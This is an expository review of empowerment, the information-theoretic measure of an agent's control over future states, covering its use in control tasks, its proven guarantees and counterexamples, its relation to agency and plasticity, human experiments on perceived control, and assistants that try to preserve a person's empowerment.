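Tiomkin and colleagues used their linear approximation to control a single pendulum, a double pendulum and a pole on a cart, supplying the equations of motion for each. For the single pendulum, they used a horizon of half a second and limited the torque to 1 newton-metre. The agent pushed with full torque at first, reached the upright position after about 13 seconds, and then needed only tiny torques to stay there.

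They repeated this with two related scores. One measures how strongly a single early push affects a much later state, and the other how strongly it affects the whole path that follows. Both brought the pendulum up in about 10 seconds, so the result doesn't depend on the exact formula, perhaps because all three scores are high where the system amplifies small pushes. The approximation also converged as the simulated time steps became shorter.

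Like the acrobot, the double pendulum has a motor only at the joint between its two parts, but its agent could apply any torque up to the limit instead of only the two extremes. The agent raised both parts and balanced them without a ready-made balance action. This suggests that Jung and colleagues needed that action because their torque options were too coarse, not because empowerment fails to favour the upright position.

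All these controllers treat scoring and acting as separate steps, which the newer controller of Chung and colleagues partly merges.

### Seeking control as preparation for later tasks

An agent that has learned to seek control may learn other tasks faster. Schneider and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent could wait or move in four directions. They computed the empowerment of every cell from the known transitions and trained the agent with these values as its reward. Then they continued training with a reward for reaching a particular goal cell instead. For the simpler algorithms, they trained a separate copy of the agent for every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm.

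The benefit over an agent trained from scratch depended on the learning algorithm:

- With REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy directly from the rewards of whole runs, the pre-trained agent needed less experience to learn its goals. This was also true when moves sometimes went astray to the left or right.
- With an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict rewards, pre-training still helped, but the advantage was smaller.
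- With PPO, a more advanced method of the same kind, there was no clear improvement.
- With DQN, which learns the value of each action, the pre-trained agent learned faster and performed better in the end, but the difference was small compared with REINFORCE.

Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, which PPO and DQN already achieve by other means. They expect larger benefits in more complex worlds but haven't tested this.

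They also used REINFORCE to compare the two policies from the start of this section. Pre-training with either policy gave the agent a better start than no pre-training. The agent learned new goals faster with the capacity-maximizing policy, where it seeks out cells with high empowerment, than with the capacity-achieving policy, where it tries to get the most information from its actions wherever it is.

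Pre-training helped less with a short horizon, and also with one that was too long, because almost every cell scores the same at 32 steps. The best horizon depends on the world. The discounted sum over all horizons did well without requiring a choice of horizon, and its results hardly changed with the discount factor. However, the method needed the exact transition probabilities of a small grid, and the comparison counts only the experience needed after pre-training. The baseline agent had no preparation, so the results don't show whether another kind of preparation would work as well.

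### When several agents seek control

In a group, one agent's actions can reduce another's control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the other agents' possible actions as noise. The agents take turns dividing their power among their own actions by water-filling, given the noise from the others, until no agent can gain by changing its division. Each agent then takes the action that leads to the highest score, assuming for this step that the others do nothing.

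The first test used two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent turned its own hinge, sensed only its own angle, and sought empowerment over a horizon of 1.3 seconds. When one motor was much stronger, that agent usually reached upright and held the other down through the tendon. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could end up upright. With a torque limit below about 0.5 in the simulation's units, neither agent reached upright by seeking its own empowerment. "Upright" includes anything within 57 degrees of vertical, so these outcomes don't all require precise balancing.

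The paper calls it cooperation when both pendulums get upright, although neither agent was trying to help the other. Each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent has when the motors are very unequal. In another version, the right agent chose its actions to raise the left agent's empowerment. The left pendulum could then get upright with a much weaker motor than before, and with an even weaker one when the right agent was stronger.

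The second test used 125 simulated agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. With only this rule, they soon all moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent also steered to maximise its control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

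A likely reason is instability, as with the upright pendulum. Neighbours' influence cancels any small turn an agent makes when it moves with them, but amplifies the turn when it moves against them. This would also explain why, when 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of a single leader, the 99 aligned with one another and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

These patterns may depend on the choice of sensor. In 2019, Charlesworth and Turner simulated agents that maximise the number of different views they could have of their neighbours. The agents formed a cohesive flock with a shared direction instead of the two streams. The two models also differ in their actions and methods of calculation, so the sensor may not be the only cause of the difference. The tests of SEE give a cleaner comparison, because changing only the sensor sent the robot to the ball instead of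 the centre of the arena.

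## Does more control make goals easier to reach?

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues use this example to introduce *preparedness*, the advantage of being able to do many things. They propose empowerment as a measure of preparedness, and hypothesise that an agent that seeks empowerment without a specific task will behave in ways that help with many tasks. They support this hypothesis with examples such as pole balancing, but do not establish when it holds. They note that it clearly fails when the goal is a state with low empowerment, because the agent won't seek that state out.

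The hypothesis is easy to prove in the simplest case. Suppose a deterministic world has N states, and someone picks one at random as the goal. The probability that the agent can be there after n steps is |R_n(s)|/N, which equals 2^{E_n(s)}/N, so each extra bit of empowerment doubles it. With two steps, the corridor agent can reach three of the five cells from cell 1 and all five from cell 3.

This argument assumes that the result of each action is certain, that a near miss is worth nothing, and that every state is equally likely to be the goal. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, the October 2026 paper by Ji and colleagues, proves a weaker guarantee that also covers actions with uncertain results. It also gives counterexamples in which more control does not help the agent or makes it do worse.

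### Central states

The early evidence concerned states that are close to all others, as measured by *closeness centrality*, which is 1 divided by the sum of a state's shortest distances to all other states. This measure depends on the whole world, while n-step empowerment depends only on what lies within n steps. *On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compared the measures in two deterministic worlds.

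Empowerment and centrality were strongly correlated in two environments, but only at suitable horizons. The first was a grid with a pushable box, where 30 steps from the start generate 419,121 combinations of agent and box positions. The horizon there had to be long enough for the agent to reach the box. The second was a random network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Almost every node in the network scored the same when the horizon was too long.

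A correlation is to be expected, because the two measures count the same thing. A state at distance d is out of reach at the d horizons from 0 to d − 1. For an agent that can wait, the distances from s therefore add up to

Σ_j d(s, j) = Σ_{n≥0} (N − 2^{E_n(s)})

In the corridor, this gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 for cell 1 and 4 + 2 = 6 for cell 3. Empowerment at every horizon determines closeness centrality exactly, but a single horizon gives only one term of the sum. How well that term predicts the total depends on how uniform the world is. Salge and colleagues point out that a region with different rules just beyond the horizon can make that prediction wrong.

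### The radius of the reachable futures

Ji and colleagues replace distances between places with divergences between distributions, which also works when there is chance. Let S_+ again be the state at a random later time set by γ, and let 𝒫(s) be the set of all distributions of S_+ that some policy can produce from s. They prove that

E_pot(s) = min_q max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s)} D(p ‖ q)

Here q is any distribution over states, treated as a candidate centre. The inner maximum finds the reachable distribution furthest from q, and the outer minimum chooses q to make that largest separation as small as possible. Potential empowerment is therefore the radius of the smallest ball that contains every reachable distribution, with Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of distance.

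For the lamp with the unreliable wire, the centre gives "lit" a probability of 1/5. Pushing and waiting are each 0.322 bits from the centre, and this distance equals the capacity found earlier.

The proof starts from an identity that holds for any set of skills from s and any q:

Σ_z p(z) D( p(s_+ | z) ‖ q ) = I(Z; S_+) + D( p(s_+) ‖ q )

The left side is an average, so it can't exceed the largest divergence in 𝒫(s), and the last term is never negative. The information therefore can't exceed the radius for any set of skills. The best skills attain this bound, which we can show by setting q to their average distribution. If some reachable distribution were further from q than the capacity, occasionally using a skill that produces it would raise the information, but the information is already at its maximum. The distributions produced by an optimal set of skills are all equally far from the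 centre. They are also corners of 𝒫(s), which means no mixture of other reachable distributions can produce them.

Ji and colleagues conclude that agents seeking potential empowerment go to central states. A state is central if very different futures are reachable from it, even if it isn't in the middle of a room. On an empty five-by-five grid, the middle cell is the central state, and the trained agent walked there. A second grid of the same size has walls that form a hallway with a key at the top, and the agent can enter certain areas only if it carries the key. It can move in four directions, stay, and pick up or put down the key. Starting at the bottom of the hallway, the trained agent walked past the centre to the key, picked it up, and came back to the centre. Being in the centre cell with the key is a different state from being there without it, and the agent can reach more futures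 when it has the key.

These values are lower bounds. An exact calculation would need every corner of 𝒫(s), and there can be as many as there are ways to assign one action to each state. Instead, the program sampled up to 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state, found the best behaviour for each reward function, and ran Blahut–Arimoto on the results.

### Doorways and saved attempts

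Empowerment also measures how much effort an agent saves by committing to one skill. Suppose the agent makes repeated runs from s, each ending at a random time, until one of them ends in a target state. Let N(s → s_+) be the expected number of runs if it draws a new skill for each one, and N(s → s_+ | z) the number if it uses skill z every time. Ji and colleagues prove that

E_pot(s) = max_π E[ log N(s → S_+) − log N(s → S_+ | Z) ]

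The expected number of runs is 1 divided by the chance of success on each run. If a random skill ends in the target one time in eight and the right skill one time in two, the agent needs 8 runs on average when it picks skills at random and 2 when it commits to the right one. Committing cuts the expected number of runs by a factor of four, or 2 bits. The formula follows because the difference between the logarithms of the two expected numbers is log( p(s_+ | s, z) / p(s_+ | s) ), and the average of this difference is the mutual information.

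The formula counts attempts that each start from s, not steps of travel. It holds for every state in a finite world, so it doesn't by itself prove that doorways score highly. The paper relies on its grid calculations to show that, and in them the door scored highest at long horizons.

Counting cells shows why. Take two rooms of three by three cells, joined by a single doorway cell in the middle of the wall between them, and an agent that can stay or move in four directions:

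| Steps | Cells within reach from the middle of a room | Cells within reach from the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 (3.32 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) |
| 3 | 11 (3.46 bits) | 15 (3.91 bits) |
| 4 | 14 (3.81 bits) | 19 (4.25 bits) |

With two steps, the middle of the room is a better starting point than the doorway, where walls block some of the agent's moves. With more steps, the doorway is better because an agent there can spread out into both rooms, while an agent in the middle of the room uses up steps getting through the door. An agent in the doorway reaches a given target every time if it follows the right plan, but only once in 15 attempts on average if it picks one of the 15 cells at random.

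In a continuous world, the chance of hitting an exact point is usually zero, so the number of attempts is infinite. Ji and colleagues therefore add a variant in which the agent draws a new skill wherever the last one ended, instead of returning to s. The information the first skill carries then equals the average reduction in *temporal distance*, which measures how hard it is to get from one state to another and stays finite in continuous worlds. On the grids with doors, this variant also peaked at the openings.

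### A guarantee for rewards drawn at random

To connect control with goals, the paper imagines an agent in state s with a set of skills. Someone then draws a reward r(s_+) for every state, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The average over many such draws is

J(s) = E_r[ max_z E[ r(S_+) | s, z ] ]

Each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero, so any skill fixed in advance earns zero on average. J(s) therefore measures how much the agent gains by choosing its skill after seeing the rewards. With N states, each reward has variance N, so splitting every state in two to describe the same world more finely doesn't change the returns.

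Ji and colleagues prove that in a finite world

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S_+ | S_0 = s) / (c √(2π))

with the information in natural units, of which one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The constant c is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.80. In bits, the guarantee is therefore about 0.34 times the effective empowerment of the skills. If the skills attain the capacity, it is 0.34 times potential empowerment.

The proof has two steps. The agent does at least as well as if it had only two options, one particular skill z and a skill drawn at random. When two quantities average zero, the larger of them averages half the expected gap between them. Here the gap is bell-shaped, and its standard deviation is

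‖u_z‖ = √( Σ_{s_+} N (p(s_+ | s, z) − p(s_+ | s))² )

which measures how far the results of skill z depart from the average results. The gain is therefore at least ‖u_z‖/√(2π). The second step shows that the information can't exceed c times the root-mean-square of ‖u_z‖ over the skills. Skills can't be easy to tell apart unless their results differ, and differing results are what let the agent profit from a choice.

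The guarantee is weak when there are many outcomes. If K skills lead with certainty to K different states, we can calculate the gain exactly:

| Outcomes | Empowerment in bits | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.03 | 4.03 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.37 | 7.06 |

The actual gain is 2.3 times the guarantee with two outcomes and 5.1 times with sixteen. In the paper's own tests, the guarantee was also closer to the actual gain when actions led more reliably to their targets.

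J(s) is measured from s onward, so it excludes the effort of reaching s and any reward the agent misses while waiting for a task. It also doesn't measure how fast an agent learns, which Schneider and colleagues measured in their pre-training tests. They also chose goals without favouring any cell of the grid, which made those tests more likely to support the hypothesis.

Ji and colleagues cite a better-known theorem that runs in the opposite direction, from goals to options. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues show that when the reward is uncertain and the world has certain symmetries, optimal agents tend to prefer actions that keep many future options open. Keeping options open can therefore be a by-product of pursuing a goal well, but it doesn't follow that an agent that pursues options will do well at a given goal.

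### When chance blurs the outcomes

A higher guarantee doesn't imply a higher gain. In the paper's counterexample, one state has two skills, each of which always reaches a different target. Another state has three skills and three targets, and each skill reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit, compared with 0.57), but the gain from choosing is higher in the second (0.95, compared with 0.80), because a third target gives the agent another chance of a high reward, even though the agent sometimes misses the target it chose.

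These gains use a reward variance of 2 for the two targets and 3 for the three, because the rule sets variance equal to the number of states. If both states belong to one world, where every target has the same variance, the order changes and the state with two targets is narrowly ahead, with a gain of 0.56 standard deviations of the reward against 0.55. The counterexample holds again if the three skills are slightly more reliable. If each reaches its own target with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the gain is 0.59 standard deviations, while empowerment is still only 0.66 bits.

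The conclusion therefore holds, but it depends on skills having random outcomes. If each skill leads to a single state with certainty and all rewards have the same variance, each extra reachable state raises both the empowerment and the expected value of the best reward, so both measures rank states in the same order.

### When near misses count

The random rewards of neighbouring states are unrelated, so a state next to an excellent one may be terrible. But in physical space, rewards usually change gradually. If a robot has to put a cup on a table, placing it a millimetre to the left makes no difference.

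Ji and colleagues describe a world with K skills, each leading in one step to its own target, where all the targets lie within a distance ε of one point. An observer who can tell the targets apart gets γ log K bits about the skill. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. For example, with 1,024 targets within one centimetre of a point and γ = 0.95, the agent has 9.5 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, choosing the best skill instead of the worst increases the agent's return by at most 0.019. Empowerment grows without limit as K increases, but the bound on this gain stays the same.

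The example requires a sensor that can distinguish arbitrarily close targets. As with linear systems, noise or limited resolution keeps the capacity finite. If the targets lie on a line and the final reading has noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre, targets within a centimetre of the centre can provide at most 0.5 bits, however many there are. The empowerment figure then reflects useful differences only if the noise matches the scale on which rewards vary, so setting the noise level requires some knowledge of the goals.

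### When some goals matter more

The guarantee shrinks if rewards vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a weighted combination of states. Ji and colleagues prove that the guarantee has to be multiplied by the reward's smallest standard deviation across all directions. If the reward doesn't vary at all in one direction, the guarantee is zero, although the actual gain may be positive.

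The gain from control can also vanish. Suppose K skills again lead to K different targets, and the reward is uncertain but always the same at all K targets. The agent has γ log K bits of control, but its choice of skill never affects its reward.

Seeking empowerment can also leave an agent worse off than it needed to be. If only the three blurred targets ever carry a reward, the agent still prefers the state with two reliable targets, where it earns nothing. Salge and colleagues named this exception for a single goal, and here it applies to a range of possible goals. Without information about the goals, empowerment ranks states only by how much control the agent has in them.

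### Adding a goal to the measure

One remedy is to count only the control that is compatible with a goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Goal-directed Empowerment*, define

max_p(a) I(A; S_n | S_0 = s), subject to E[ Q(s, A) ] ≥ Q̄_s

where A is a sequence of n actions and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence a and then acts as well as possible. The threshold Q̄_s is the lowest average reward the agent will accept. If it is low enough, the constraint has no effect and the result is ordinary empowerment. If it is as high as possible, only optimal sequences remain.

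Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 3 and wants to reach cell 5 in as few steps as possible. With a horizon of one step, going right means that the whole trip takes 2 steps. It takes 3 if the agent stays put first and 4 if it goes left:

| Longest average trip allowed | Right | Stay | Left | Goal-directed empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 bits |
| 2.5 steps | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 1.30 bits |
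| 2 steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Allowing an average delay of half a step preserves most of the agent's control, while requiring the shortest trip removes all of it. In a state where several action sequences are equally good and end in different places, the agent would keep some control even under the strictest threshold.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani set a separate threshold for each state, because a single average over all states wouldn't determine how much reward the agent may give up in each one. They compute the result using a version of Blahut–Arimoto with an extra term that favours sequences with a high Q. They use the method to plan in small grid worlds with known transition probabilities, where the agent observes the full state. They accept that keeping control usually reduces reward, but expect it to help when goals change often and without warning.

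Other methods add empowerment to the reward instead of setting a threshold. Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe one by Leibfried and colleagues that maximises a weighted combination of reward and empowerment. It improved the early stages of learning for simulated walking robots. Another method, *empowered skills*, rewards a robot for both success and varied results. This helped in table tennis, where an opponent can exploit predictable play.

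These measures protect the current goal, but they count all distinguishable outcomes equally for later goals. In the corridor, the agent that accepts an average trip of 2.5 steps keeps 1.30 bits partly by sometimes going left. It would get the same score even if its next goal could only be cell 4 or cell 5.

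## Is influence over future states the same as agency?

Empowerment counts the outcomes open to a system, regardless of what chooses among them. This makes it attractive as a measure of agency, because researchers can apply it to a bacterium, a robot or a company without first deciding whether any of them has beliefs or goals. But leaving out what does the choosing is also the main reason to doubt that empowerment measures agency at all.

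The case for the measure is that a system whose actions all lead to the same future cannot steer anything. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses the example of throwing a stone, which makes the world measurably different from how it would otherwise have been. Agency in this sense requires that the system could follow at least two policies that lead to different futures outside it. A machine with only one possible action has a capacity of 0 bits at every horizon, no matter how active it appears. When capacity is above zero, its size gives the degree of agency.

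### The same score for a planner and a coin

The argument against equating the two is that capacity is a maximum over policies, so how the agent actually chooses its actions doesn't affect it. As Capdepuy put it, "the actual controller of the agent is not considered". In cell 3 of the corridor, a program that plans routes and a program that picks moves at random both have a capacity of 2.32 bits over two steps. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, though few people would say that filling the tank made it more of an agent.

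If we instead measure the influence a controller exerts, we can favour the wrong controller. Take the lamp that has a working button but also switches by itself one time in ten, and suppose four controllers can see the lamp before deciding whether to press. The table gives long-run averages in bits per step. Influence is the directed information from presses to the lamp, and plasticity, which the next part defines, is the influence of the lamp on the presses.

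| Controller | Influence exerted | Plasticity | Time the lamp is dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.53 | 0 | 50% |
| Presses whenever the lamp is lit | 0 | 0.47 | 90% |
| Alternates between the last two rules | 0.27 | 0.34 | 70% |

All four have the same potential empowerment, 0.53 bits per step. The coin-tosser exerts all of it without any purpose, while the controller that keeps the lamp dark exerts none.

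The same difficulty affects a definition in Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, a preprint that describes agency as the capacity to act on predictions. It sets three conditions:

- Choice: H(A_0 | S_0) > 0, so the state doesn't fully determine the action.
- Effect: I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) > 0, so the action makes a difference.
- Predictive asymmetry: H(S_1 | S_0, A_0) and H(S_0, A_0 | S_1) differ, so predicting the result from its causes is harder or easier than inferring the causes from the result.

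The coin-tosser meets all three conditions without predicting anything. Its choice has 1 bit of entropy, its effect is 0.53 bits, and the two uncertainties in the third condition are 0.47 and 1.47 bits. The controller that keeps the lamp dark fails the first two conditions. Any deterministic planner fails the first if S_0 contains everything it uses to decide. Hafez and colleagues found a clear asymmetry in a simulated running robot and almost none in a double pendulum, which takes no actions. But random actions can also produce the asymmetry, as they do in the lamp example.

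### Plasticity

The useful controller differs from the coin-tosser in how it responds to the lamp. Abel and colleagues call the capacity to respond to observations *plasticity* and define it as empowerment in the opposite direction. For a run of n steps, an agent's plasticity is

max_e Σ_{t=1}^{n−1} I(O_1, …, O_t; A_t | A_0, …, A_{t−1})

Here O_t is the observation that follows action A_{t−1}, and e ranges over the environments of interest. With only one environment, as in the table, the maximum drops out. Each term measures how much information the observations so far give about the next action, given the earlier actions. An agent that follows a fixed plan scores zero, as does one that responds only to its own past actions. A deterministic agent can score well. For example, the controller that keeps the lamp dark presses one time in ten, always because of what it saw, so it scores 0.47 bits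 per step.

The agent and environment are symmetric in this scheme because each receives signals from the other and sends signals back. Abel and colleagues conclude that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof only requires swapping the two labels. In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations. More chips let Alice make more kinds of bet, which raises her empowerment and gives Bob more to respond to. The result also means that even a very capable agent has no empowerment in an environment that does not respond to its actions.

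The two influences compete for the same bits. Together they make up the mutual information between actions and observations, which can't exceed what either sequence can hold. For a particular agent in a particular environment, therefore,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × min(log |A|, log |O|)

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. With a button and a lamp, the limit is 1 bit a step. Abel and colleagues prove a version for any two stretches of time and show that an agent can reach the limit in either direction, which leaves nothing for the other. (Their printed formula counts a stretch from step a to step b as b − a steps. This would make the limit zero for a single step, so the count here includes both ends.)

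One illustration of the trade-off is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and chance sets the light. The lever's control over the light rises in equal steps from room to room until it is complete in the last. The mouse can learn most from the light in the first room and influence it most in the last.

The trade-off limits only the influence an agent actually exerts. A highly responsive agent can still have high potential empowerment, because that depends on what another controller could do in its place. An agent can also observe during one stretch of time and exert influence during another. In a working draft, Csaky derives a similar limit from the interface. If everything that links the agent's actions and observations passes through a channel of at most b bits, the two influences together can't exceed b bits.

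Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Whether this works depends on which kind of empowerment they mean. If they mean the influence exerted, the controller that keeps the lamp dark isn't an agent, but it would become one by tossing a coin at every second step, which would make it worse at keeping the lamp dark. If they mean potential empowerment, both versions of the controller are agents and the separate coin-tosser isn't, which seems more sensible. An ordinary thermostat would also be an agent under this second reading.

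Plasticity also doesn't measure whether a response serves any purpose. A controller that pressed whenever the lamp was dark would have the same plasticity of 0.47 bits and keep the lamp lit 90% of the time. In a deterministic environment, plasticity is always zero, because the agent's own actions already determine everything it observes. A chess program therefore has zero plasticity against an opponent that always answers the same moves in the same way. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, since a deterministic environment can still look random to an agent that forgets.

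Autonomy is another distinct property. In 2008, Bertschinger and colleagues defined it using the conditional mutual information between a system's successive states, I(M_t; M_{t+1} | environment), where M_t is the system's internal state. A system can have high autonomy without controlling anything. For example, a clock that starts at a random second carries log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits about its state from each second to the next, but may affect nothing outside itself. Only the alternating lamp controller has any autonomy in this sense, because it has to remember which rule comes next.

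### Control that an agent can use

An agent may have control but not know enough to use it. Csaky proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while its observations reveal nothing about the hidden state of the world, and that it can also identify that state perfectly and have no empowerment. For example, a robot may be able to work a light switch without finding out the position of a hidden latch.

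Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, show how learning the hidden state can make control usable. Active inference is a theory in which agents act both to bring about the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The simulated agent stands in a T-shaped maze with cheese at one end of the crossbar and a shock at the other, placed at random. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it has gone left or right, it can't leave. Empowerment is calculated here from the agent's own beliefs about its next observation:

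| Situation | What the agent expects | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | Cheese or shock with equal chances on either side; an arrow at the cue | 1 bit |
| After going left or right | The same observation whatever it does | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | Cheese, shock or the arrow, depending on its action | 1.58 bits |

Visiting the cue does not change where the cheese is. Someone who already knew the cheese's location would have had 1.58 bits from the start. The extra 0.58 bits come from knowing the context, as in the example of the button whose wire may be broken.

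The three scores that Wilson and colleagues treat as profiles of intermediate, zero and high agency all belong to one agent at different points in one maze, so they describe its situation more than the agent. Their discussion gives two further reasons for caution. An agent that always wants cheese will always visit the cue and then take the cheese, so the influence it actually exerts is zero throughout. And in a standard version of the maze, where the sensors also report position, every action has a distinct result from the beginning, so the cue adds nothing to the score. They propose counting only the observations an agent has preferences about. They also suggest that AI systems with high scores need to be governed through their preferences and not only through physical limits, but the preprint's only experiment, this small maze, doesn't test that.

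Tsiokos's *feasible empowerment* counts only action sequences that use no more resources in total than the agent has at the start. If each move in the corridor uses one unit, staying put uses none and the agent starts with one unit, then in two steps from cell 3 it can reach three cells instead of five. Its feasible empowerment is then 1.58 bits, down from 2.32.

The same preprint uses feasible empowerment as one part of a three-part test for being an agent. The second part requires a set of safe states in which the agent always has the resources for some action that is certain to keep it in the set. The third checks whether a coarse description of the agent stays stable while it follows a given policy. Only the third part depends on how the agent chooses its actions, so an agent that chose at random would do as well on the other two as a planner with the same body.

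Tsiokos also shows how a modelling error can make a system appear to have agency. Suppose an outside schedule switches a system between two settings. Modelling the setting as the system's choice gives 1 bit of empowerment, while modelling it correctly, as part of the surroundings, gives none. These tests use a small ring-shaped world, and Tsiokos makes no claim about real organisms.

### How people judge their own control

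Experiments can show whether people keep track of something like conditional mutual information, though they can't settle what agency is. In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022) had participants explore an artificial world with three states (a square, a circle and a triangle), three actions (yellow, blue and magenta) and no rewards. A hidden rule, which changed without warning, made the next state depend either on the action or only on the previous state, with some randomness.

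Participants periodically predicted what would follow each of two actions in the same state. Different predictions implied that they thought they had control. The researchers compared these answers with I(A_0; S_1 | S_0), which they call transfer entropy. In their model of how people estimate it, a "spectator" predicts the next state from the current one, and an "actor" also uses the action. After each step, the model subtracts the probability the spectator gave the outcome from the probability the actor gave it. If the actor gave it 0.8 and the spectator 0.4, the evidence for control is 0.4. A running average of these differences determines which of the two the model relies on. This average only approximates mutual information, which would average the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit.

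Among 50 participants, the combined model correctly predicted 72.1% of judgements about control around rule changes, compared with 66.5% for a model with only the actor. The difference is modest but statistically clear, and the combined model also fitted overall behaviour better in two further experiments, with 32 people in a brain scanner and 54 in a study of stress. People also used a shortcut. Only one of the two controllable rules allowed the same state to occur twice in a row, and participants in the first experiment recognised control more often under that rule (82.3%, compared with 75.6%).

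In the stress experiment, participants first received either controllable or uncontrollable electric shocks. Uncontrollable shocks lowered their later estimates of control and made them rely more on the spectator, to an extent that depended on their anxiety. The control people believe they have can therefore differ from the control the task gives them. *Sense of control buffers against stress* reports strong associations between felt control and stress in samples of 473 and 295 adults. Its tasks varied in difficulty but were all controllable, so it provides evidence about the feeling of control, not about whether people can detect when they lack control.

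An agent also has to experiment to find out whether it has control. Ligneul and colleagues show in a simulation that an agent that never explores can settle into one state forever, which hides its control. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022) found that judgements of control improve from childhood to adulthood, partly because people get better at choosing actions that reveal how much control they have.

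*Infants and Mobiles*, which models how infants learn about cause and effect, criticizes controllability scores for detecting influence only when actions make outcomes more predictable. This criticism is fair for scores that measure how much uncertainty an agent removes, but it doesn't apply to mutual information. Suppose a mobile hangs still unless the infant acts, in which case it swings left or right at random. An infant that acts half the time has 1 bit of influence, even though its actions make the mobile less predictable.

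Detecting one's influence also differs from representing oneself as its source. In the preprint *From Prediction to Self*, independent researcher Ye (2026) compares a small neural network's predictions with and without knowledge of its own actions. The network could use its actions to improve its predictions, but a probe of its internal state recognised only 12.3% of the moments just after it had acted. Adding feedback about its actions helped make that information readable.

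### Do people seek empowerment?

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for control in the records of 29,493 people playing *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to discover up to 720 others. The game gives no external rewards, yet the players tried almost 4.7 million combinations, an average of 158 each.

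The study defines an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make, which is 83 for "human" and one for "alien". This is a count, not a quantity in bits. Because it covers combinations with every element in the game, including those the player hasn't found, it measures an element's potential in the game as a whole rather than what the player can do next.

Players tended to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment (regression coefficient 0.47, compared with 0.04 in simulated random play). They were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with high empowerment, whereas recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop. Brändle and colleagues conclude that players combine a drive for empowerment with a tendency to try elements they have used less often.

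Brändle and colleagues replicated the result online with a simpler version of the game. In another version, where the elements had no recognisable meaning, the effect of empowerment disappeared. The team infers that people use their knowledge of the world to guess which elements will be productive. But removing the meanings also removes any interest players had in the things themselves, so the comparison can't show whether players chose "human" for what they could make with it or because humans interested them more than other elements did.

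## Can it measure the control people keep when AI assists them?

An assistant can get people what they want while leaving them with little influence over what happens. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or move the objects and let the person walk. Du and colleagues favour the second kind of help. Their assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment instead of guessing their goal, because someone with more control should find it easier to reach whatever goal they have.

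To compute this, we treat the person's actions as the input and the assistant as part of the environment. Let a^H be the person's action, a^R the assistant's action and π_R the assistant's policy. The transition probabilities that the person faces are

p_R(s_1 | s_0, a^H) = Σ_{a^R} π_R(a^R | s_0) p(s_1 | s_0, a^H, a^R)

and the person's empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E_H(s; π_R) = max I(A^H_0, …, A^H_{n−1}; S_n | S_0 = s)

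The score is the maximum over the person's action probabilities, with the assistant's policy π_R held fixed. The assistant then looks for the policy that gives the person the most control. If the assistant behaves unpredictably, its actions count as noise and lower the score.

Suppose a person stands in cell 3 of the corridor, and a robot operates a door between cells 3 and 4. Over two steps, the person has log 3 = 1.58 bits if the robot keeps the door shut and log 5 = 2.32 bits if it keeps the door open. If the robot carries the person to cell 5 whatever they do, the person has 0 bits, even if cell 5 is where they wanted to go.

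### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed keeping people's empowerment high as part of a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics. Du and colleagues later turned the idea into a reward for a learning assistant and compared it with goal inference, in which the assistant works out a person's likely goal from their actions. In their grid world, blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal, and the assistant can move the blocks. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

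| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
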